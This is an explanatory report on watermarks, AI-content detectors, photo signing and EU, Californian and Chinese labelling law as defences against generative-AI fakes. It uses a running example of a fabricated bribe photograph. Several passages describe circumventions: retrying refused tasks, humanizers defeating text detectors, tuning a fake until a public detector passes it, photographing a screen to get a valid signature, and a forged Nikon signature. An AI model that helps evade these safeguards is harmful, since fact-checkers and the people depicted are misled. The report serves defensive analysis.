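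A model that is six months behind can still do harm. In another Epoch AI study, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Refusals also didn't help much in AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, occasionally declined a task, so the testers tried again a few times.

The gap is wider for a person with one computer. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, that compares open models by the hardware they need. The best model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best for a single graphics processor scored 40, which is 23 points below the top. Kimi K3, one of the leading open models, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running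 it on at least 64 AI chips. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the frontier in a year or less. Someone who can't wait can rent the hardware or use a website that runs a larger open model.

These estimates all cover language models, so they don't show how far open image generators lag behind closed ones. They also matter only for misuse that needs the newest abilities, and the fake news story in the running example doesn't need them.

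### Is partial coverage worth having?

The main argument for measures with partial coverage is that most people leave their tools on the default settings. They have no reason to remove a mark and may not know that it exists. Liu and colleagues give the example of a student who might reorder sentences or replace a few words in a watermarked essay, but is unlikely to use a sophisticated attack. A watermark can be useful against this student even if an expert could remove it.

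Defaults matter for operators too. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that most of the apps that named their underlying model used one from a handful of developers, mainly Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. Many operators now have to add a watermark themselves. If those developers built robust watermarks into their models, an operator would have to make an effort to remove them. Ordinary fine-tuning may still erase such a watermark, but a few developers could raise s across a large part of the market.

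Critics of partial coverage reply that it creates false confidence in unmarked content. Suppose a newsroom knows that coverage is 63% for AI images in general, and concludes that an unmarked image has a 20% chance of being AI-made. If the images it receives come from people who avoid marking services, the real chance is 38%. Among 964 unmarked images, the newsroom would expect about 190 to be AI-made, but 364 would be.

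Wider adoption could make this problem worse. Suppose ordinary users make 360 of the 400 AI images and use marking services for 70% of them, while deceivers make the other 40 and use marking services for only 10%. If 90% of marks survive, about 133 of the ordinary users' images and 36 of the deceivers' have no detectable mark. Together, these AI images make up 22% of all unmarked images.

Suppose every service that ordinary users choose starts marking its images. Only 36 of ordinary users' images remain without a detectable mark, and AI images fall to 11% of all unmarked images. This spares the fact-checker about 100 images to investigate. But the deceivers still have 36 unmarked images, which make up half of the AI images that the detector misses. People would have good reason to trust unmarked images more on average, and the deceivers would benefit from that trust.

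Whether partial coverage does more good than harm therefore depends largely on how people react when they find no mark. A newsroom can only gain from the marks it finds if it still investigates unmarked images as carefully as before, but if it stops investigating them, it could easily end up worse off than if nobody had marked anything. Detection tools can reduce this risk by reporting "no mark found" rather than "not AI-generated".

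A fact-checker needs to estimate what share of AI images of the kind in question carry a mark, because the average for all AI images can be very misleading. The rate for ordinary users' images is probably suitable for an unmarked holiday picture from an ordinary account. It is much less suitable for a photograph of a candidate accepting an envelope of cash, posted by an unknown account days before an election. If that photograph is fake, whoever made it had a strong reason to choose a tool that doesn't mark its images, so the missing mark should hardly change the fact-checker's estimate of how likely it is to be fake.

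## What works without the generator's cooperation?

If the person in the running example makes the photograph at home with an open model, no operator marks it, filters it or records the request. But the person has to get the model from somewhere and publish the picture somewhere, and other people can act at both points. Measures at either point depend on those people's cooperation instead of an operator's.

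### Detectors that look for accidental traces

A detector can look for signs of AI generation that nobody deliberately added. To build one for images, developers train a network on labeled photographs and generated images to score how likely an image is to be AI-made. The network learns which features distinguish the two, and the detector classifies any image that scores above a threshold, often 0.5, as AI-made.

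Some of those clues have nothing to do with generation. *GenImage*, a widely used collection, has a compression bias, which *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) reduces by compressing all the generated images in the same way. Without this correction, a detector could score well by recognising JPEG compression, then fail on a generated image that a platform has compressed. Genuine clues can also be specific to the generators in the training data. A new open model, or a custom pipeline with unusual post-processing, may leave different traces. *Fleet* (2026) adds that laboratory collections often neglect resizing, compression and other changes made to images after generation.

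Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a more realistic test, *WildAIGC-Bench*. They followed news events and fact-checks to find 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had really circulated. They accepted an image only if there was evidence of its origin, such as the creator's admission or the original photograph, without using a detector to choose it. They added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects and tested 24 detectors, including general-purpose AI models given only the image and a question. The table shows some of the results.

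| Detector | Kind | AI images found | Photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | General-purpose model | 60% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K3 | General-purpose model | 57% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General-purpose model | 41% | 1.7% |
| B-Free | Trained image detector | 36% | 3.1% |
| PE-518 | Trained image detector | 23% | 1.7% |
| FakeVLM | Language model specialised in forensics | 67% | 49.5% |

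Yu and colleagues' own detector, PE-518, had an average accuracy of 95% on eight older test collections, counting AI images and photographs equally. On the new images its accuracy was 61%, where guessing would give 50%. All ten trained image detectors did worse on the new images than they did on average on the older collections.

The general-purpose models relied partly on information other than traces. Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the wildfire. When the researchers cropped away the captions and logos around 126 of the images, the general-purpose models' detection rate on them fell by about 13 percentage points. Some of these fakes may also have been in the models' training data. The models would have less information to help them judge a new picture of a candidate at a private meeting.

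Small edits are especially hard to catch. Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 AI-edited pictures. In 17 of these pairs, most detectors accepted both versions as genuine. The person in the running example could therefore start with a real photograph of the candidate shaking hands and add only the envelope.

Even so, a detector can help a fact-checker considerably. In the earlier example of 400 AI images and 600 photographs, a missing mark was almost no help. A detector with Gemini's rates would flag 240 of the AI images and about 9 of the photographs, and an unflagged image would have about a 21% chance of being AI-made, down from 40%. In testing, B-Free caught 79 of the images that Gemini missed, so flagging every image that either detector flags would raise detection to 73% and wrongly flag at most 4.7% of photographs.

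The same detector would be much less useful to a platform that scans every upload. If 1,000 of a million uploads were fake, Gemini's rates would give 600 correct flags and about 15,700 wrong ones, so fewer than 4% of the flags would be correct. A platform could use the flags to choose images for human review but couldn't reasonably delete every flagged image.

In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) call detectors the main line of defence against hostile use of open models. They guess that Microsoft's own detectors are about 95% accurate when the generator is known and nobody is trying to fool them, but hostile users will try. In one of the company's experiments, attacks on a detector worked 41% of the time, but 2% of the time after the developers had trained it on such attacks. Young and colleagues recommend limiting outsiders' queries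 to detectors and hiding the detectors' scores, because attackers can exploit open access to them, as they can with watermark detectors.

A detector's correct result can also mislead people. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph can make a near-copy with an image generator, have a detector flag the copy as AI-generated, and present that result as evidence that the original is fake.

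### Detectors for text

Some text detectors measure how predictable a passage is to a language model, since models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Others are classifiers trained on human and AI writing. Both have trouble with humanizers, commercial tools that rewrite AI text to evade detection.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on academic abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%, although such detectors are marketed as having false-positive rates below 1%. Some of the abstracts may contain AI text, so these figures are upper limits on the detectors' false-positive rates. Both detectors missed more than 96% of the AI versions that a humanizer had rewritten, so they flagged disguised AI text less often than the original abstracts.

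A cleaner test uses human writing from before chatbots existed. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses peer reviews from 2013 to 2015, some to set the detectors' thresholds and others to count false positives.

Text from newer generators is hard to detect even without a humanizer. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) tested five detectors on human text and on rewrites by current models. Only one detector scored above 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing. Humanizers can change a number or drop a name, which matters less to someone inventing a story about a bribe than to an honest writer.

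### Signing genuine photographs

Fakes are hard to recognise, so camera makers have started to help photographers prove that their pictures are genuine. The camera attaches a signed C2PA record when it takes a picture. Leica's M11-P was the first consumer camera to do this, in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Google's Pixel 10 camera app signs every JPEG. Google wants to sort media by whether there is proof of how it was made, because it cites research in which people who saw labels only on AI content wrongly assumed that everything else was real.

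This depends on the camera maker protecting the signing key. In September 2025, Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane by putting the picture into a file in Nikon's format and using the camera's multiple-exposure mode. Nikon suspended the service, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates.

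Nikon then revoked the certificates, which should have made software reject the forgeries. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than six months later, one of Adobe's tools still reported a forged signature as valid. Another tool reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. The C2PA standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional because of privacy concerns.

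Golaszewski and colleagues also changed the location recorded in a signed Pixel 10 Pro photograph, and a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later, though nobody had changed the file. Version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of Golaszewski and colleagues' suggestions.

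Apple (2026) criticises C2PA for attaching its record only after capture, when software may already have altered the picture. Apple's own system, Reference Image, came out with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works* describes the main steps.

1. During manufacturing, the camera sensor receives a private key that never leaves it. Apple certifies the matching public key and records which sensor belongs to which phone.
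2. When someone takes a picture in Reference mode, the sensor signs the raw data before other software can change it. The phone's security processor signs part of the record too.
3. Apple's servers check both signatures and confirm that the sensor and the phone belong together.
4. The servers turn the raw data into a finished picture and sign it, with a window of time in which the photographer took it.

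Apple can reject pictures from a compromised sensor and revoke earlier approvals, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026), which describes a test version of the software. Viewers therefore have to trust Apple and its servers.

None of these designs prevents someone from photographing a screen. Developers raised this objection to Apple's system, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). The person in the running example could display the fake on a good monitor and photograph it in Reference mode. The sensor would accurately record the light from the monitor, and the signature would be valid. Because this requires no stolen key, Apple would have no security failure to detect.

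A more common problem is that most genuine photographs have no signature. Suppose again that 400 of 1,000 images are fakes, none of them signed. If photographers signed 5% of the 600 genuine ones, an unsigned image would have a 41% chance of being fake, compared with 40% before the check. If they signed 95%, the chance would be 93%. A missing signature would then be useful evidence, but it would also make the 30 unsigned genuine photographs look very suspicious.

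Use is still fairly low. Apple's photo verification mode is off by default and works only with the main camera. Help Net Security's *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* (2026) reports that the mode was unavailable in China at launch and that iPhones sold in the EU can't take photos with it. Platforms also discard the C2PA records that cameras attach. Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* found that, as of April 2026, viewers on Instagram or X normally saw no verifiable record of a picture's origin, even if the photographer had signed it.

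Signing helps most when a photographer expects people to deny that a picture is real. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that the human rights group WITNESS and its partners started building signing tools about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. If a candidate really did take an envelope of cash, a signed photograph of it would be hard to dismiss as AI-generated. Signing helps an innocent candidate less, because a signature can't prove that a meeting never happened.

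### Matching copies of known images

Once somebody has identified an abusive or fake image, platforms can look for copies of it using a fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the image. In a simple version, software shrinks the image to an 8-by-8 grid and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average, which gives 64 bits. A platform calculates the fingerprint of each upload, compares it with a list of known fingerprints, and treats the upload as a copy if it differs from one of them by, say, no more than 5 bits.

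If the fingerprint bits of unrelated images were as random as coin tosses, two such images would match by accident about once in 2 trillion comparisons. A platform that compared a billion uploads with a list of a million fingerprints would make 10¹⁵ comparisons and get about 450 false matches. Real images share many patterns, such as a bright sky above dark ground, so this simple fingerprint would produce more false matches than that. Practical systems use better fingerprints, but Young and colleagues still consider the method too unreliable to confirm an image's origin automatically, and costly at scale. They recommend it for experts who examine important cases by hand.

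Matching depends on whoever maintains the list and on the platforms that use it. The Internet Watch Foundation, for example, supplies technology companies with fingerprints of child sexual abuse images its analysts have confirmed. This works well against pictures that people share repeatedly, because an analyst has to review each one only once, but it doesn't catch a newly generated picture, which isn't on any list. Someone with an image generator can make a new picture every time, and analysts have to review each one.

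### Restrictions on where models spread

Model-hosting sites can act before anyone makes an image. Civitai, which hosted tens of thousands of models of real people, became much stricter in 2025 under pressure from payment companies. On April 23, it banned self-harm content and several kinds of sexual content and made models of real people harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card processor still wasn't satisfied, and the site had to stop taking card payments on May 23, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The same month, Civitai announced a complete ban on models of real people.

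Many of the models soon turned up elsewhere. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight hosting sites for image models whose descriptions advertise something that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. It found 23,947, mostly for sexual images or for copying protected characters. Of those that first appeared in April 2025, 62% were on CivArchive, a site that lists models from other sites and publishes no content rules, and 79% of the ones on CivArchive had arrived from Civitai on April 24, the day after the new rules. The number of new models of this kind on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

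By May 2026, CivArchive listed 997 models that were still available after Civitai had removed them. After Civitai banned models of real people, users organised to move over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 33,804 such models on Civitai before the ban, so roughly 15% reappeared on Hugging Face. The others may be on smaller sites, in private groups or on people's own computers, where no host can remove them.

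These figures measure how many models remained available, so they don't show whether people made fewer deepfakes. The ban probably deterred some casual users, who could no longer find a model of a celebrity by searching a popular site. Determined users could still find one by looking a little further.

One weak point of the archive is that about a quarter of the CivArchive models Wang and colleagues studied have copies on Hugging Face, uploaded by just 424 accounts. Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report violations, but 80% of the archive's folders there have no description or an empty one, so few people would notice what they contain. Wang and colleagues propose that hosting sites share fingerprints of the models they ban. This would find exact copies but miss files that had been changed even slightly.

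Hugging Face also runs models on its own servers, through a feature called Spaces, and could filter what they produce. In June 2026 the non-profit AI Forensics asked nine of the most popular image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited had any output moderation. AI Forensics also set up its own Space, which collected requests without producing images. It received 1,081 requests in a week, 73% of them sexual, though nothing about the Space advertised this use.

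The same month, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user was sharing more than a dozen add-ons for making fake nude images of people in and around politics. Hugging Face forbids this material and had removed some similar tools after earlier reports, but most of the accounts behind them still existed.

Payment firms and app stores have power over a service only if it needs them. Card processors could pressure Civitai because it sold memberships and credits, and Apple could threaten xAI because many people use Grok through the App Store. Neither can do much about free files on a website.

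### What could still act in the running example

If the person runs an open model at home, they don't have to satisfy an app store or payment firm. A hosting site could remove an add-on that depicts the candidate, but the person can make their own from about 20 photographs. The base model would stay available because it has many legitimate uses. The remaining chances to intervene come when the person publishes the story and the photograph.

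The third party's website offers more opportunities to intervene. If it charges for images, a card processor can cut it off. If it runs on a rented server or a service such as Spaces, the host can add a filter or shut the site down. These decisions affect all the site's users at once, but somebody has to notice the site first, and its operator can move to another provider.

| Measure | Who has to act | Open model at home | Third party's service | Main errors |
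|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing models | Model-hosting sites | Before the download | Before the operator downloads the model | Copies survive elsewhere |
| Cutting off the service | Payment firms, app stores, server hosts | No effect | While the service is running | The operator can move, and honest users lose access |
| Image detector | Platform or fact-checker | After publication | After publication | Gemini missed 40% of fakes and flagged 1.6% of photographs |
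| Text detector | Platform or fact-checker | After publication | After publication | Two detectors missed over 96% of humanized text |
| Signed photographs | Camera makers, photographers and platforms | When someone checks the picture | When someone checks the picture | Most genuine pictures are unsigned, and a photograph of a screen can pass |
| Matching copies | List keeper and platforms | After someone identifies the fake | After someone identifies the fake | New versions get through |

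Anyone can use Gemini, so the person can keep changing the photograph until Gemini's detector finds nothing, as with a public watermark detector. A fact-checker who later ran the same detector on the published picture would also find nothing, and would need other evidence, such as where the candidate was that day or an original photograph without the envelope.

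## What do the laws require of developers, operators and users?

Until recently, most operators could choose whether to mark what their models produced. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way and to make the marks detectable. It also requires some people who publish AI-made content to label it visibly. Article 50 doesn't require output filters or refusal training.

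According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), an amendment called the AI Omnibus gave systems already on the EU market extra time, until December 2, 2026, to start marking content. That period is over, so the duty now applies to both old and new systems, though nobody has to mark content made before August 2.

Much of the detail is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The Commission approved the text on July 20 but put off formal adoption until every translation was ready (European Commission, 2026). Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on November 5, has the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

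### Providers, deployers and private people

The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers, which don't correspond exactly to developers, operators and users. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and offers it or puts it into service in the EU under its own name, whether or not it charges. The provider of a hosted service is normally its operator. A company that modifies another provider's system, for example with new training data, and runs it under its own name becomes the provider of the new system. The third-party website in the running example would therefore be a provider even though it did none of the original training.

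A deployer, such as a newspaper or an advertising agency, uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than a purely personal, non-professional activity. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The provider's hidden mark isn't enough, because viewers can't see it.

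Deployers must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A fake news site might try to use this exception by having an editor approve each story, though a superficial grammar check wouldn't count. The exception doesn't cover photographs.

Private people have no labelling duty under the Act. The European Commission gives the example of individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. An activity is professional if it regularly brings in money or is part of someone's job, business or freelance work. A campaign's paid consultant who posts the photograph of the candidate with the envelope must therefore label it, while a voter who posts it on their own initiative doesn't have to. A volunteer who follows the campaign's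 instructions would probably come under the campaign's duty.

This exemption covers only the person's own duties. The app's provider must still mark the output, even if a customer uses the app to make a family Christmas card. Other EU and national laws still apply to the person.

### Which content needs a mark?

The guidelines exempt standard editing and small changes, so grammar correction, light stylistic polishing and translation don't require a mark. Source code doesn't require one either. Anthropic watermarks its model's translations, which is more than the guidelines require. Adding or removing an object requires a mark if it changes the meaning of a picture. For example, a provider whose system adds an envelope to a real photograph of a handshake has to mark the result.

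The exemption for translation makes it easier to launder marked text. Someone could give a marked news story to a translation service and get back a story with no detectable mark, even though the service followed the guidelines.

### Open-source systems and open weights

An open-source licence doesn't exempt an AI system from Article 50 of the EU AI Act. But the marking duty doesn't apply to people who publish open-source components, including models, that aren't AI systems in themselves. The Commission only encourages them to build in marking tools where proportionate and feasible. Article 50 also doesn't explicitly apply to general-purpose models, whether open or closed.

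A developer who publishes only a model's weights probably has no duty to mark outputs, because weights alone aren't a complete system. The duty probably does apply if the developer publishes the same weights inside a ready-to-use image program. For general-purpose models that present systemic risk, the Commission adds that marking may be part of the developer's separate duty to reduce that risk.

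The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary set of measures that companies can follow to show that they comply with Article 50. An early version, the *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025), would have gone further by committing signatories that release open-weight models to encode a mark in the weights during training. Its glossary describes the security of such a mark as "inherently limited", because the key has to come with the model, at least implicitly. However, Christ and colleagues' scheme can keep its key secret even from people who have the weights.

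The European Commission published the final Code on June 10, 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The final Code no longer includes the commitment to mark open weights. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) encourages model providers to build watermarking in at the model level and make it easy for others to use, but it defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary.

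Two other provisions make allowances for software that people run or change themselves.

1. Signatories must keep the private keys that sign metadata secure, except where the setting makes this impossible, as it may when the software runs on the user's own machine. A user who can extract the key can sign any picture with it, so a valid signature would then reveal little about where the picture came from.
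2. Signatories must forbid people to remove metadata marks intentionally, usually in their terms of use. For open-source systems and models, a notice in the documentation is enough.

The draft's commitment would have done little against a person determined to remove the mark, but it would have reached many operators that run a model unchanged. Under the final Code, each of those operators has to add a mark itself, and to do so it needs to know that it counts as a provider.

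### How robust does a mark have to be?

Article 50 requires marking and detection to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The European Commission defines robustness as the ability to identify a provider's AI-made content accurately under varying conditions, including common alterations and adversarial attacks. Under this definition, a mark that survives compression but fails against every deliberate attack isn't fully robust.

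Under the Code, marks should withstand a long list of ordinary and malicious changes. The ordinary ones include compression, screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and printing and scanning a picture. The malicious ones include removing a mark, copying it onto other content, and regenerating the content. Some of these are the most effective attacks on current text watermarks, so a provider whose marks had to withstand all of them couldn't offer a text generator.

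The technical feasibility qualifier avoids this result. Providers don't have to use a technique that isn't yet developed or available on the market, and the "state of the art" doesn't have to include research that is still experimental. Providers can also take costs into account. But feasibility is an objective standard, so a small company can't call a method infeasible just because it lacks the staff to install it. Providers must update their marks as the technology improves.

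The Code sets no minimum detection rate. Until there are recognised benchmarks, signatories test their marks using their own, and they choose which attacks are plausible for their kind of content. Each provider therefore writes much of its own threat model, although authorities can review it. A text watermark may get excellent results against synonym replacement and light paraphrasing, but its results will probably be poor if the provider also tests a full rewrite by a model that doesn't watermark its output. The provider may still comply with those poor results, because no feasible watermark does much better.

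The requirements apply to the combination of marks, so providers can use one mark to make up for the weakness of another. For images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF, signatories must use at least signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens needs no watermark, which would exempt the headline of the fake news story but not the story. Logging or fingerprinting outputs is optional and can't replace the marks.

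The Code should also make it easier to find the right detector for a suspicious picture. By February 2, 2027, signatories must have at least one way to do this, such as a standard method for passing queries to the right detector, a publicly readable signal in the content that names the detector, or a detector that several companies share.

Signatories also promise not to offer or advertise tools whose purpose is to circumvent the marks. The promise doesn't bind anyone else, and Article 50 contains no general ban on removing a mark.

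### Who has signed the Code?

On November 18, 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, 103 of them for the section on marking and detection. These include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs. The list doesn't include xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

A company that hasn't signed the Code may still comply with Article 50, but it has to show authorities how, ideally by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and it can expect more requests for information. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance. The list of signatories is most useful as a sign of which companies intend to cooperate, and many of the operators who matter most here would never appear on it. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the image models used most often in other companies' apps came from two developers, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs.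 Stability AI hasn't signed. Black Forest Labs has, but its signature doesn't commit it to marking the weights it releases.

### The four setups under EU law

| Setup | Who has to mark the output? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hosted app | The app's operator, as provider | The person can try to remove the marks afterwards |
| 2. API, marking optional | The company behind the API, if it offers a finished system | It may be offering only a model |
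| 3. Open weights at home | Probably nobody, if the developer released only weights | There is no duty to enforce |
| 4. Third party's service | The website's operator, as provider | Authorities have to find and reach the operator |

The second setup is the hardest to classify because the same API can serve two kinds of customer. The guidelines treat a customer who uses a finished system without modifying it as a user, even if the customer connects it to other software, and the company that offers the system must then mark its output. A customer who builds a new app on somebody else's model becomes that app's provider and must make sure its output is marked. Optional marking makes sense for app builders, who may want to use their own mark. It is harder to justify for the person in the running example, who only wants one photograph and one story and requests them with a short script.

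In the third setup, the person may have assembled the sampler and the rest of the pipeline themselves. They might then count as a provider, because a provider can be an individual and can build a system for its own use. But the Commission's example of an own-use system involves companies and public authorities, and a court seems unlikely to apply the duty to a private hobbyist. Even if one did, an authority would have no practical way to check what people generate on their own computers.

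In the fourth setup, by contrast, the duty is clear because the website offers a system under its own name. It makes no difference whether the website charges, has modified the weights or uses an open-source licence. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU if they offer the system in the EU or people use its output there, except where that use is only incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised. Deployers outside the EU have to label deepfakes that they post on the globally accessible internet. A professional disinformation network in Russia could therefore be legally required to label its fake photographs, but it would have no intention of complying.

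National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules. The EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while a small website with a turnover of €500,000 could be fined at most €15,000. The fines give large companies, which were already the most likely to mark images in 2025, a much stronger reason to comply than small operators have.

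### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act imposes duties on people whom Article 50 doesn't cover. The version the governor signed in October 2025 set August 2, 2026, as the start date for its main rules. These rules apply to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than a million monthly users. Producers must offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but they don't have to do so for text. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, again as far as is technically feasible.

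If the company licenses the system to someone else, the law also requires the contract to make the licensee keep the system's ability to add the hidden disclosure. If the company learns that a licensee has disabled it, the company must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. This could work well between two businesses that know each other. But when the weights are downloadable, the developer usually doesn't know who has changed them, and revoking a licence doesn't delete anyone's copy.

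Starting January 1, 2027, the 2025 amendment prohibits sites from knowingly offering the source code or weights of a generative AI system for download if the system doesn't add the required disclosures. This rule could affect the third setup before the person downloads anything, which no part of Article 50 does. Its reach is uncertain because the disclosures are compulsory only for systems with over a million monthly users, which may exclude obscure models, and because a site must know that a system doesn't comply. From the same date, large online platforms may not knowingly strip standard provenance data from content and must let users inspect that data.

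China's labelling measures, which took effect on September 1, 2025, rely more on platforms and the people who post. Companies that offer generative AI services must add visible labels to content that could confuse the public, and hidden labels to file metadata. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. A company can leave out the visible label if a user asks, but the user is then responsible for labelling, and the company must keep a record for at least six months.

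Chinese platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and, if they find one, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user declares the content to be AI-made, the platform tells viewers that it may be AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but the platform detects other signs of AI generation, it labels the content as suspected to be AI-generated. Users must declare any AI-made content they post, and private individuals are not exempt as they are in the EU. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously remove or forge labels, or to provide tools for doing so.

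Under these rules, the person who generates the photograph at home does have a duty when they post it. But they can lie, and the platform then has to rely on the same detectors that miss many fakes.

### Laws about the content itself

Some laws apply no matter which tool someone used. In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people, including realistic AI-made ones, without their consent. It also gave platforms until May 19, 2026, to set up a way for victims to request removal. A platform must take the image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows of.

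This law works without a watermark or a cooperative operator. The victim only has to find the image and report it, so the law is useful against images made at home with an open model. But the harm has usually begun by the time the victim reports the image, and a slightly different version doesn't count as an identical copy. The law also wouldn't apply to the fabricated photograph of the candidate, because it isn't an intimate image.

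In the EU, platforms that only distribute other people's content are neither providers nor deployers under Article 50. The European Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not require them to. The Digital Services Act separately requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections, and labelling deepfakes is one of the measures they can choose. Hosting services must also process reports of illegal content, but whether a picture carries an AI label does not affect whether it is illegal.

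The candidate could report the photograph to the platform and, depending on the country, sue for defamation or complain under election law. To take the person to court, the candidate would usually have to identify them, and the platform may have account records that help. A standard AI mark probably wouldn't help, even if the photograph had one, because under the Commission's guidelines marking should show how content was made and shouldn't process information about who created it.
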